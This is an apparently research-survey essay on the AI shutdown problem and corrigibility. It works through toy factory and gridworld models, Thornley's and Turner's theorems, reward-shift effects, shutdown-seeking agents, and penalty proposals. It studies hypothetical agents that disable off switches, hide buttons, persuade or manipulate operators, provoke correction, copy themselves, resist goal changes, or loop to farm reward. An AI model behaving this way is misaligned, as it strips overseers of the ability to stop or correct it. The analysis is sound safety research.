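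Defenders of the counting argument have replied that it can work even if goals aren't equally likely. Suppose simpler goals are more likely, with a goal's probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A shuffled goal might seem almost as simple as the original, since its description only adds an instruction to swap two entries. If each goal that favours shutdown has many shuffled versions that favour staying on, those versions might still be more likely in total.

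The difficulty is the length of the instruction. Specifying one of n swaps takes about log₂ n bits, which divides the probability of each shuffled goal by n and cancels the advantage of having n of them. The instruction must also describe enough of the environment to identify what follows shutdown. If this takes b more bits, the argument guarantees only that the shuffled goals together have 2^−b times the probability of the original. With b = 100, that is less than 10^−30. The true ratio could be much higher, because some shuffled goals have short descriptions of their own.

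In the tree, three of the simplest goals are to see as many 0s as possible, as many 1s, or as many blanks. Two of the three favour living, and this ratio stays the same however many steps follow. So for goals over observation histories, a preference for simplicity could make the tendency to favour living much weaker than 2^T to 1, though three examples are too few to show this in general. For goals over action-observation histories, simplicity makes less difference, because "die in step 1" is as short a goal as "live in step 1".

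Turner and Tadepalli defend the argument in another way, without assuming that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function or the reward used in training, and picks an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can always turn a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If n rearrangements do this for every such setting, and they all lead to different settings, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first.

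In the three-ending version of Pac-Man, an agent that maximises utility is retargetable from death to survival, and so is a crude rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no setting changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, since people want to direct the same method at many tasks.

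The retargetability argument extends the theorem to agents that are far from optimal, which addresses a weakness of the original. It does not answer Thorstad, because it still counts settings without establishing which ones developers will use. Krakovna and Kramár have tried to connect the argument to trained agents, and Turner later called his results for optimal agents practically irrelevant to alignment. Retargetability does help describe what designers need, which is a method that they can direct at almost any task without changing how the agent responds to shutdown, so that no choice of task gives it a reason to resist.

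All these counts involve shuffling the reward for being off with the other rewards, but designers can fix that reward themselves. If being off always earns 0, every reward function that gives all other states more than 0 favours staying on, and no reward function that gives them all less than 0 does.

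## Whether being switched off is itself scored

A reward function's domain may leave out the off state. Under the usual convention, every step after shutdown then counts as 0. Whether 0 is a good or bad score depends on the rewards the agent receives while running.

### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose the designers add the same number c to the reward for each step. The total reward for a run of T steps then changes by c × T. If every run has the same length, all the totals change by the same amount and the agent behaves as before. But if the agent can influence the length, a positive c favours long runs and a negative c favours short ones.

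*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The agent does best by taking the shortest path, but if it gains 1 point per step instead, it does best by never reaching the goal.

In the widget example, suppose the operators deduct b widgets from the agent's total for each step it works, perhaps to account for electricity. Over two working steps, Leave is worth 0.6 × (2 − 2b) and Disable is worth 0.9 × (1.8 − 2b). When b is 0, the agent disables the button, as before. Once b exceeds 0.7, it leaves the button alone, even though the button is unchanged.

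Engineers sometimes shift rewards for reasons unrelated to shutdown. For example, subtracting the average reward from every step can speed up learning, but in tasks that can end, it may also change which policy is best. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) shows how to prevent this. If the shift subtracts b from every running step, it must also subtract b from every step the agent would have spent in the off state. With a discount factor γ below 1, those subtractions add up to b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), counting from the step on which the run ends, and the final reward must fall by this total. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, it must fall by 10 instead of 1.

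The constant can also arise without anyone choosing it. Many systems learn a reward function from people who compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. The standard method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and it uses clips of equal length. Adding a constant raises both totals equally, so no number of comparisons can reveal it. Knox and colleagues say the problem arose dramatically in their own experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often force every task to have a fixed length. But a working off switch allows the length to vary again, so if the agent keeps maximising the learned reward, its incentive to seek or avoid shutdown may then depend on an arbitrary constant.

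An alternative proposal is to assume that people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are best, it also changes those judgements, so people's comparisons between clips can reveal the constant.

### Agents that loop and agents that stop early

Trained agents respond to the default zero. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that resemble the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive, and another is always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that popular algorithms of this kind implicitly gave the end state a reward of 0. Positive rewards gave agents an incentive to move in loops, collecting reward without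 finishing the task. When rewards were mostly negative, as they often were early in training, agents commonly cut the episode short to avoid further penalties.

The example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first step, 0.477 for the last, and almost nothing for going back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert exactly gives a discounted return of about 0.77. Going back once, repeating the first step, and then going to the goal gives about 1.06, so the agent gets a higher return by departing from the expert's path.

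Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by adding an entry to the state that marks when a run has ended, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for the ended state. The same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. If the task is to keep going as long as possible, an agent with always-positive rewards may succeed whatever the discriminator has learned. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes a matched pair in which the agent can end the run or continue until time runs out. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping does well in the −1 task and badly in the +1 task.

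Newer systems can have a similar problem. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for actions that a program could recognise as bad, such as destructive commands. With penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing scored 0 and nothing else could score higher. They call this the inaction trap, and avoided it by also rewarding task completion. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, adding the penalties to that reward cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, and the agents took about three times as many productive actions. If being switched off also scored 0, penalties alone would likewise leave no option that scored higher, but an idle agent is still switched on, so these results aren't evidence that such agents would seek shutdown.

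### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the default zero in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI's predictions are a weighted average over every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones. No computer could run AIXI, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about.

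AIXI's models of the world have an odd feature, which is that the probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action:

chance of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of every possible next observation)

If a model gives one observation a probability of 0.5, another 0.3 and all others 0, the missing 0.2 is the chance of death. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a permanent death state with a reward of 0. That zero follows from adding up rewards only over futures in which the agent receives them, so nobody has to write it into the model.

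An agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and at least one action has an expected reward above 0. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible result into the best. In the usual setting, where the probabilities add up to 1 and the shift applies to every state, the same shift would not change the agent's behavior.

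An agent with positive rewards may still risk death. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives a larger reward but has a one in two chance of killing the agent first. If the reward at step t has a weight of 1/2^t, always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the risky reward is 2, but 4/3 if it is 4. The theorem about avoiding death covers only certain death, whereas an off switch usually creates only a chance of it.

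AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and it can learn only while it is alive. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its world is safe or that its world kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 0.11, even if that is the world it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying from the actions it actually takes eventually falls to zero, though it may still believe that some action it has never tried would be fatal. A real system could avoid this mistake if its operators restarted it with a record of past shutdowns.

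Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the range of rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a hazard and that designing a safe way for it to destroy itself would be difficult.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability represents death. It could instead mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. They examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst about whatever the agent doesn't know. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is an endless series of zeros, so the rule gives the same result as the death interpretation. If rewards range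 from −1 to 0, the worst future is −1 forever, so the agent no longer has an incentive to seek missing probability. The suicidal behaviour therefore depends on interpreting missing probability as death.

This objection matters for AIXI, but much less for a machine with an off switch, where shutdown is a known event. Wyeth and Hutter also note that if the gap does mean death, and the agent has a general utility function instead of a sum of rewards, someone must assign a utility to histories that stop, because the convention no longer supplies one.

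### Choosing a value for being off

Let v be the value of being off in the widget example. Give the agent a third option in step 1, Press, which stops it for certain. The expected values are now:

- **Disable:** 0.1v + 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.1v + 1.62
- **Leave:** 0.4v + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4v + 1.2
- **Press:** v

Leave beats Disable once v exceeds 1.4, the threshold from Soares and colleagues' theorem. Press beats Leave if 0.6v exceeds 1.2, so Press is the best choice once v exceeds 2.

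| Value of being off | Disable | Leave | Press | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.20 | 0 | Disable |
| 1.7 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.70 | Leave |
| 2.5 | 1.87 | 2.20 | 2.50 | Press |

When v is between 1.4 and 2, the agent leaves the button to its operators, as a solution to the shutdown problem requires. The electricity charge has the same effect, because subtracting b from the reward for each of two working steps changes the comparison exactly as setting v = 2b would.

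The window exists only because disabling the button wastes material. If it wastes none, Disable is worth 0.1v + 1.8, and Leave beats it only when v exceeds 2, which is also where Press overtakes Leave. The window then shrinks to the single point v = 2, where all three actions are worth 2 and the agent is indifferent. In general, the window is three times as wide as the loss from disabling. A loss from pressing would also widen the window, by raising its upper end. If pressing lost the agent 0.3 widgets, Press would not overtake Leave until v reached 2.5.

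The window also moves with the agent's productivity. If an undisturbed run makes W widgets and the penalty for disabling the button is still 0.2, the window runs from W − 0.6 to W. Suppose the designers choose v = 1.7 for a factory that makes 2 widgets. If better machinery raises output to 3, the agent disables the button, and if a shortage of material cuts output to 1.5, the agent presses the button itself. A fixed v works only while the designers' estimate of the agent's prospects stays accurate. This is a reason to calculate v with a correction term, as utility indifference does.

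In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes exact indifference between a short run and a long one as a "knife edge" that designers will rarely hit, because any improvement to either run gives the agent a preference about when it shuts down. This assumes that the agent can rank every pair of runs, so Thornley proposes removing the comparison between runs of different lengths.

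### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately giving an agent only one final goal, which is to be shut down. People make the agent useful by putting obstacles between it and shutdown, then removing them once it has done some work. In the factory, the operators could lock the shutdown button away and let the agent press it after it had made two widgets. The agent would value the widgets only as a way to reach the button.

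They claim three advantages. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below some threshold, and trainers could reward an agent whenever it pressed a shutdown button. Second, an agent whose goal is to shut down cannot do anything further once it has reached that goal. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting, or make more, to reduce the chance of error.

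The third advantage is that the goal works as a tripwire. If developers worry that an agent may learn to hack, they can keep its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that learns to hack would then open the safe and switch itself off.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that an agent that seeks shutdown may manipulate people or do harm to bring it about. An agent asked for pictures of cute animals might produce disturbing ones until its users shut it down. Even if the agent only pesters people, they may shut it down so often that it gets little done. Thornley thinks such agents are unlikely to be of much use.

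Goldstein and Robinson reply that these are failures of the obstacles, and that developers can learn from them because the agent ends up off. They also suggest a slow shutdown, in which operators respond to bad behaviour by cutting the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing, without switching it off. Suppose being off is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. Honest work is worth 0.81 if it leads to shutdown after two steps. Causing alarm is worth 0.9 if the operators switch the agent off after one step, but only about 0.59 if a slow shutdown takes five.

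The slow shutdown could work only if the operators can make the agent harmless without giving it what it wants, and if the agent expects them to do so every time. In an emergency, they may switch it off immediately. The tripwire also protects people better against some abilities than others. An agent can crack a safe to reach its button without hurting anyone, but one that manipulates its operators is using a dangerous ability on the people the tripwire should protect.

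Goldstein and Robinson accept that a less useful agent carries a "safety tax", which gives some firms a reason to build more dangerous agents. In response, they propose using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process, then building agents with other goals for deployment. They concede that the deployed agents would have no tripwire.

Training could also give an agent a slightly different goal from the intended one. An agent rewarded for pressing a button may come to value pressing it, and disconnect the button so it can keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson mention the negative rewards studied by Martin and colleagues as a possible remedy, because they build the goal into the rewards instead of tying it to a button. Other variants of the goal would be worse. An agent that wanted to shut down as many times as possible would have a reason to protect itself between shutdowns, and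 one that regarded every copy of itself as part of itself might do great harm to make sure none survived.

Even if training succeeds, the agent may resist attempts to change its goal, because a different goal would make it less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this and argue that an agent can be safe without being corrigible.

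## Ranking outcomes and ranking conduct

An agent that resists a change of goal poses much the same problem as one that resists shutdown. People want it to start doing something else, and its current goal gives it a reason to stop them. Turner studies this with a small model of correction in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). The problem he finds comes from scoring only the final state, so an obvious remedy is to score the agent's conduct as well.

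### A small model of correction

The agent starts in state B and acts for ten steps, and its utility depends only on the final state. In step 1 it can move left, move right, do nothing, or disable the mechanism that lets its operators correct it. If it disables the mechanism, it can then move freely among states A, B and C. After any other first move, the operators replace its policy with one that makes it end in A. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible if at least one of its best policies allows correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

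If the utility can depend on whether the correction took place as well as on the letter, there are four possible endings: A after correction, and A, B or C after disabling. Accepting correction leads to only one of these, so by the same counting argument as for shutdown, it is strictly best in at most 1/4 of the ways of shuffling the utilities. With n letters instead of three, the bound is 1/(n + 1).

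If the utility depends on the letter alone, reaching A after correction and reaching A after disabling the mechanism are the same outcome. Accepting correction is then never strictly best, because an agent that disables the mechanism can also walk to A. It is one of the best options only if A has the highest utility, which happens in 1/3 of the ways to assign three different utilities to the letters, or 1/n with n letters. The agent therefore accepts being sent to A only if it already prefers A, which defeats the purpose of letting people change their minds about where it should go.

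These fractions are shares of goals, so the objections to reading such shares as forecasts apply here too. A second result lets the designers choose any utilities, so it doesn't involve counting goals. The designers want an agent that will accept being sent to A, B or C, whichever the operators later choose. If utility depends only on the letter, even weak acceptance of all three corrections requires each letter to be at least as good as the other two. All three must then be equally good, so the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

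If the utility can also depend on whether the correction took place, the designers can rank every corrected ending above every uncorrected one. If all corrected endings are worth 4, while A, B and C without correction are worth 3, 2 and 1, the agent accepts any correction, because disabling the mechanism gives it at most 3. But if the operators would correct the agent only if it provoked them, it provokes them, because it gets 4 that way and only 3 if left alone.

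No choice of numbers avoids this. Let x be the utility of a corrected ending and y the utility of the best uncorrected one:

- If the operators will correct the agent unless it stops them, strict acceptance requires x > y.
- If the operators will leave the agent alone unless it provokes them, not seeking correction requires y ≥ x.

A fixed ranking can't satisfy both conditions, because the utilities stay the same when the operators' plans change. If x equals y, the agent is indifferent in both situations, so it has no reason either to interfere or to refrain.

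The argument assumes that the final state doesn't record how the agent came to be corrected or uncorrected. One reply to Turner's post adds a third kind of ending, in which the operators made no correction and the agent never touched the mechanism. The designers can then rank every ending with a disabled mechanism below all the others. They can also compensate the agent when it is corrected, by adding the difference between the utility it could have achieved under its old goal and what it can achieve under the new one. This agent has no incentive to disable the mechanism or to provoke a correction. Turner answers that manipulation is still one of its best options, because nothing penalises it. The respondent agrees, and gives an example in which the agent manipulates people into a correction they were about to make anyway, then erases their memory of the manipulation. The final state is the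 same as it would have been without manipulation, so no utility function over final states can favour the honest course.

Turner claims the result only for this one environment, but another reply illustrates it with a hallway in which the agent should walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If the operators change the switch to L and a minute later back to R, the agent passes the same spot several times. An agent that always moves to positions it values more can never return to where it was, so no utility over positions produces this behaviour. Adding the switch's setting to the state makes the behaviour easy to explain, but then the agent can also prefer one setting to the other, which would give it a reason to flip the switch itself.

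The model also assumes that nothing the agent does affects which correction the operators choose. If the agent can influence that choice, it may have less incentive to resist correction, because it has an incentive to manipulate the operators into sending it to the state it already prefers.

### Thornley's theorems

Turner's agent ranks final states. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that rank whole trajectories, actions included. The first concerns a state with three available actions. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The action changes only the probability of a press, so interfering costs nothing. The theorem has six premises:

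1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, after each action and each resulting state, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives it.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it left the button alone, tried to prevent a press or tried to cause one.
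4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other within a larger lottery makes no difference to it.
5. **Transitivity.** This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

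If all six hold, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

The proof is easy to follow in a version of the factory where disabling the button wastes no material. Let P be what happens if the operators stop the agent, and U what happens if it keeps running. Leave gives 0.4P + 0.6U. Disable gives 0.1P′ + 0.9U′, where P′ and U′ are the same as P and U except that their trajectories include disabling the button. By the third and fourth premises, the agent is indifferent between P′ and P and between U′ and U, so Disable is as good as 0.1P + 0.9U. By Better Chances, the agent therefore prefers Disable to Leave whenever it prefers U to P.

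Most of these premises are hard for a useful agent to violate. An agent without Backward Induction doesn't think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. The third premise is easier to violate, because an agent can rationally care about what it has done. Trajectories include what the agent does to the button, and under this premise the agent gives those acts no weight. The reward of 1 for leaving the button alone violates it. Without this premise, the proof fails because the difference between U and U′ can outweigh the better chance of continuing to run.

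Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually care whether anyone presses the button. If they seldom did, the first theorem would matter little. The second theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness (the axiom that the agent can compare any two lotteries). If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything worse than X is also worse than Y.

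Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore be paired with at most one short run that the agent likes equally, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

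The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent loses nothing by interfering. It concerns patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 facts at step 1, and doesn't care whether a step in which it discovers nothing is added just before shutdown. It must then prefer discovering nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 facts at step 1 and being off from step 2. The agent would give up all 50 facts to postpone shutdown by one step. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

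The third theorem represents each trajectory by the utility the agent gets at each step and the time of any button press. It doesn't directly assume that the agent is indifferent to its own acts, but an aversion to interfering can enter only by lowering the utility of the step in which the agent interferes. To prevent interference, that reduction must outweigh what the agent gains by interfering.

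### What a request changes

Thorstad criticises the first theorem with a story about his dog. On a walk, the dog picks up something it wants to eat, but drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating to not eating, but it prefers to drop the thing given that its owner has asked it to. Thornley's theorem covers only the first sort of preference, because nobody in the model asks the agent for anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

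The request leads the agent to believe that a press is more likely and that something is more likely to go badly wrong if it keeps running. Suppose the factory agent values a serious accident at −100 widgets and thinks that continuing to run has a 0.1% chance of causing one. Continuing is then worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 widgets. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5%, continuing is worth 2 − 5 = −3 widgets, which is worse than being off. This agent satisfies all of Thornley's premises, and the theorem now implies that it will try to get itself shut down. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, where an agent defers to people because it is uncertain what they want.

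The request also changes the trajectories that the agent ranks. Once someone has asked the agent to shut down, a trajectory in which it blocks the button involves disregard for that person's wishes, while one in which it presses the button does not. An agent that cares about those wishes won't be indifferent between the two trajectories, even if it is indifferent when nobody has asked. The agent then violates the third premise, so the first theorem no longer applies to it.

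Both replies depend on what the agent cares about. If the factory agent cares only about widgets, a request strengthens its incentive to disable the button. Suppose the request raises the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.9, and a disabled button still works one time in four. Leave is now worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 widgets, and Disable is worth 0.775 × 1.8, or about 1.4. The advantage of disabling the button has grown from 0.42 to about 1.2 widgets.

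The widget agent chooses between Leave and Disable before anyone has asked it to shut down. An agent that cares only about honouring requests it has received can do well by preventing them. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem forbids agents from preventing requests, so solving it takes more than obeying the requests that arrive.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. A trainer can lower the reward each time the agent blocks access to the button until it stops. But the agent might still hide behaviour that would lead people to press the button, argue them out of pressing it, threaten them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against each of these in turn could produce separate aversions instead of a general one, and researchers don't understand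 these systems well enough to tell which they have produced. The aversion could also hold throughout training but be too weak to stop the agent when it finds a far bigger opportunity than any it has met before.

Thorstad replies that trainers need to instil this particular aversion only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. Similarly, an agent that sometimes disobeys people may still care about them enough to stop when they urgently ask.

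Thorstad is right that the theorem can't show that future agents will resist shutdown, because it assumes away the concern that might stop them. But Thornley uses the theorem mainly as a checklist. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, we must be sure that it violates at least one premise. A considerate agent would violate the third, but we can't be sure that a given agent will unless we can check that it is considerate enough.

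### Penalties for interfering

Suppose the designers give the widget agent an aversion to disabling the button by subtracting a penalty p whenever it does so. Leave is still worth 1.2 and Disable is now worth 1.62 − p, so the agent leaves the button alone if p exceeds 0.42.

The required penalty grows with what the agent stands to gain, which illustrates Thornley's worry about strength. If an undisturbed run yields 200 widgets and the material lost is still 0.2, Leave is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 and Disable is worth 0.9 × 199.8 = 179.82, so the penalty must exceed 59.82. In general, a run of W widgets requires a penalty above 0.3W − 0.18. A penalty of 1 is more than enough for the original factory but is too small once a run yields 4 widgets.

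His worry about generality also applies, because the penalty covers only acts on the designers' list. Suppose the agent can hide the button behind a crate, at the same cost and with the same effect as disabling it. If hiding the button isn't on the list, it is worth the full 1.62, so the agent does that instead.

A discussion of *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* includes a rule that avoids the problem of strength. Any history in which the agent disables the button has a utility of 0, and every other history has the utility of its final state, which is always positive. Disabling the button loses all of that utility, so the rule works equally well for 2 widgets and for 200. The final states must have positive utility because if a run could end with a negative utility, the agent might disable the button to get 0 instead. Turner calls the rule hacky because it simply singles out the bad action,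 and notes that manipulation may still be among the agent's best options.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, sets a limit on what the task can be worth. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task part can't exceed a bound B in either direction. Among other conditions, the weights must satisfy

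α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B × α₅

where α₁ is the weight on waiting for approval, α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on avoiding irreversible effects and α₅ on the task. No opportunity can then be big enough to outweigh waiting, provided that B really is a limit. If the designers enforce the limit by capping the reward at 200 widgets, the agent gains nothing from making a 201st.

The five parts still add up to a single number. The difference comes from four of them, which score what the agent does and tells people, or how its action changes what it expects to be possible, and which together carry far more weight than the task.

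Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible when it makes a single decision, then extends the guarantee to many steps. But the extension holds only for very impatient agents. One of its conditions requires a quantity smaller than α₄ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B × α₅, where γ is the discount factor. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, that sum is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward three steps ahead less than 1/81 of the weight it gives the next one. If Thornley is right that useful agents need patience, the many-step guarantee doesn't cover them.

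The theorem also allows for parts the agent has learned imperfectly, and the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the error. Nayebi concludes that what remains is the ordinary task of gathering enough data and generalising from it. Thornley raised the same difficulty about training an aversion.

Attainable utility preservation avoids the need for a list of forbidden acts. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing:

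penalty = λ × average of |ability after the action − ability after doing nothing|

The average is over the other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the factory, the agent's ability is 1 while it is running and 0 when it is off. Doing nothing means leaving the button alone, which gives an expected ability of 0.6. Disabling the button raises this to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.3λ, and the agent leaves the button alone if λ exceeds 1.4. Hiding the button behind a crate has the same effect on the agent's ability, so the penalty is the same. If the agent presses the button itself, its ability falls from 0.6 to 0, and the penalty is 0.6λ.

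The argument about x and y doesn't apply to this measure because it isn't a fixed ranking. What counts as doing nothing depends on the operators' plans, so the penalty applies to avoiding correction when they intend to correct the agent and to provoking correction when they don't. Turner still considers the measure only a partial answer. It reliably discourages interference in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the agent would be shut off almost immediately if it did nothing. The strength λ still has to grow with the number of widgets at stake. The penalty also applies to harmless acts that increase the agent's abilities, such as repairing a broken conveyor.

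*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, without a loss of performance. The method elicits predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without sacrificing any reward. In the factory, these predictions are 2 widgets for Leave and 1.8 for Disable. An agent that chose by them would leave the button alone no matter how many widgets were at stake, because disabling it would only waste material.

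### Scoring plans by who stays in control

Byrnes proposes replacing the list of forbidden acts with a concept that the agent has learned. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he describes an agent that wants paperclips. It considers one plan at a time and judges how well the plan fits each of two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two judgements, perhaps as a weighted average, and carries out the plan with the best combined result.

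The word "remain" is essential in "the humans will remain in control" because it makes the idea cover the whole period. A plan to seize power now and hand it back in fifty years fits that idea badly, though it fits "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". A ranking of states in the distant future can't penalize the seizure. Byrnes compares the idea to going to a football game, which includes the journey, the match and what happens afterwards. People handle such ideas easily, and he expects future AI systems to do so too.

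Byrnes considers the objection that the agent might rewrite itself, or build a successor, so that it no longer cared about human control. He replies that the agent would reject such a plan because it fits the idea of humans remaining in control very badly, though the agent might still do such a thing by accident. Another objection is that an agent that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about human control. Byrnes regards that loss as an unavoidable result of caring about anything else. As evidence that it needn't be crippling, he points out that people care about more than future results and have still invented rocket engines.

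He takes most seriously the objection that the learned idea might break down in unfamiliar situations. The agent could give lower scores to plans that lead into such situations, or ask a person about them, but he calls this a hard and open question. One commenter argues that the idea will certainly contain errors, and that the agent will exploit them to fill the universe with paperclips.

In the factory example, the proposal amounts to a penalty for disabling the button. If leaving the button alone scores 1 for human control and disabling it scores 0, the weight on control must exceed 0.42 to keep the agent from disabling the button in a run of 2 widgets, and 59.82 in a run of 200. With a weighted average, enough paperclips can therefore outweigh human control, and preventing this would require a more complicated way of combining the two judgements. The proposal's advantage over a simple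 penalty is that a good concept of human control would also count against the crate, the decoy button and the threats, even if nobody had thought to list them.

### What would have happened

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that any ranking of trajectories can express human control. People can turn off a machine if it would stop when they tried, even if they never try. A trajectory in which nobody presses the off button doesn't show whether the machine would have stopped. A ranking could take account of this if the state included the button's wiring, but applying the ranking would still require working out from the wiring what would have happened if someone had pressed the button.

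Byrnes suggested a ranking of trajectories to address this point. The best outcome is that nobody presses the switch, the next best is that someone presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that someone presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that this ranking gives the AI a reason to control the person, because it requires the press and the shutdown to coincide, whereas people want the press to cause the shutdown.

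The factory example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if it keeps working after someone presses the button, and nothing else is penalized. Besides Leave and Disable, it can try to talk the operators out of pressing the button, which reduces the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1 and takes time worth 0.2 widgets.

| Action | Expected widgets | Chance of a press that fails | Expected score |
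|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Disable | 1.62 | 0.3 | −1.38 |
| Persuade | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |

The agent no longer disables the button, but it gains exactly as many widgets by influencing its operators not to press it. Any press that does occur still stops the agent, so the penalty never lowers its score, and a larger penalty would make no difference.

Byrnes answered that one could score every possible history from the outside by how corrigible the AI is in it. Histories in which the AI manipulates people would score badly, and the score could even depend on what the AI's own program was trying to do. The commenter agreed that this would work in principle but saw a problem with self-reference, because the history includes the AI's reasoning. If the AI follows some simple rule in the best-scoring history, an AI that finds that rule by searching through all possible rules and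 then acts on it produces a different history, since its reasoning includes the search. Byrnes said his idea would involve causation, counterfactuals and self-reference, which leaves open how to write it down.

Some of the commenters would change the domain again and assign utilities to policies. Unlike a function of histories, a utility function over policies can favour an agent that would obey a button press, even if nobody ever presses the button. This domain also allows an enormous range of preferences, such as a preference that one particular number inside the agent's neural network be as high as possible. A designer would have to choose a sensible function from this range, and to evaluate it they would have to find out what the agent would do if someone pressed the button.

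### What earlier work assumed

Byrnes presented his proposal as a departure from earlier work on corrigibility, which he took to be a search for a suitable utility function over future states. Much of that work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Yudkowsky's organisation. A commenter checked the papers and found that their utility and reward functions were not limited to future states. Soares and colleagues define utility over the agent's first action, its observation and its second action, which together form a complete history in their model. A paper on utility indifference also defines its reward over histories, and one on interrupting agents safely gives a reward at every step. The commenter suggested that goals over future states were a simplification for thought experiments.

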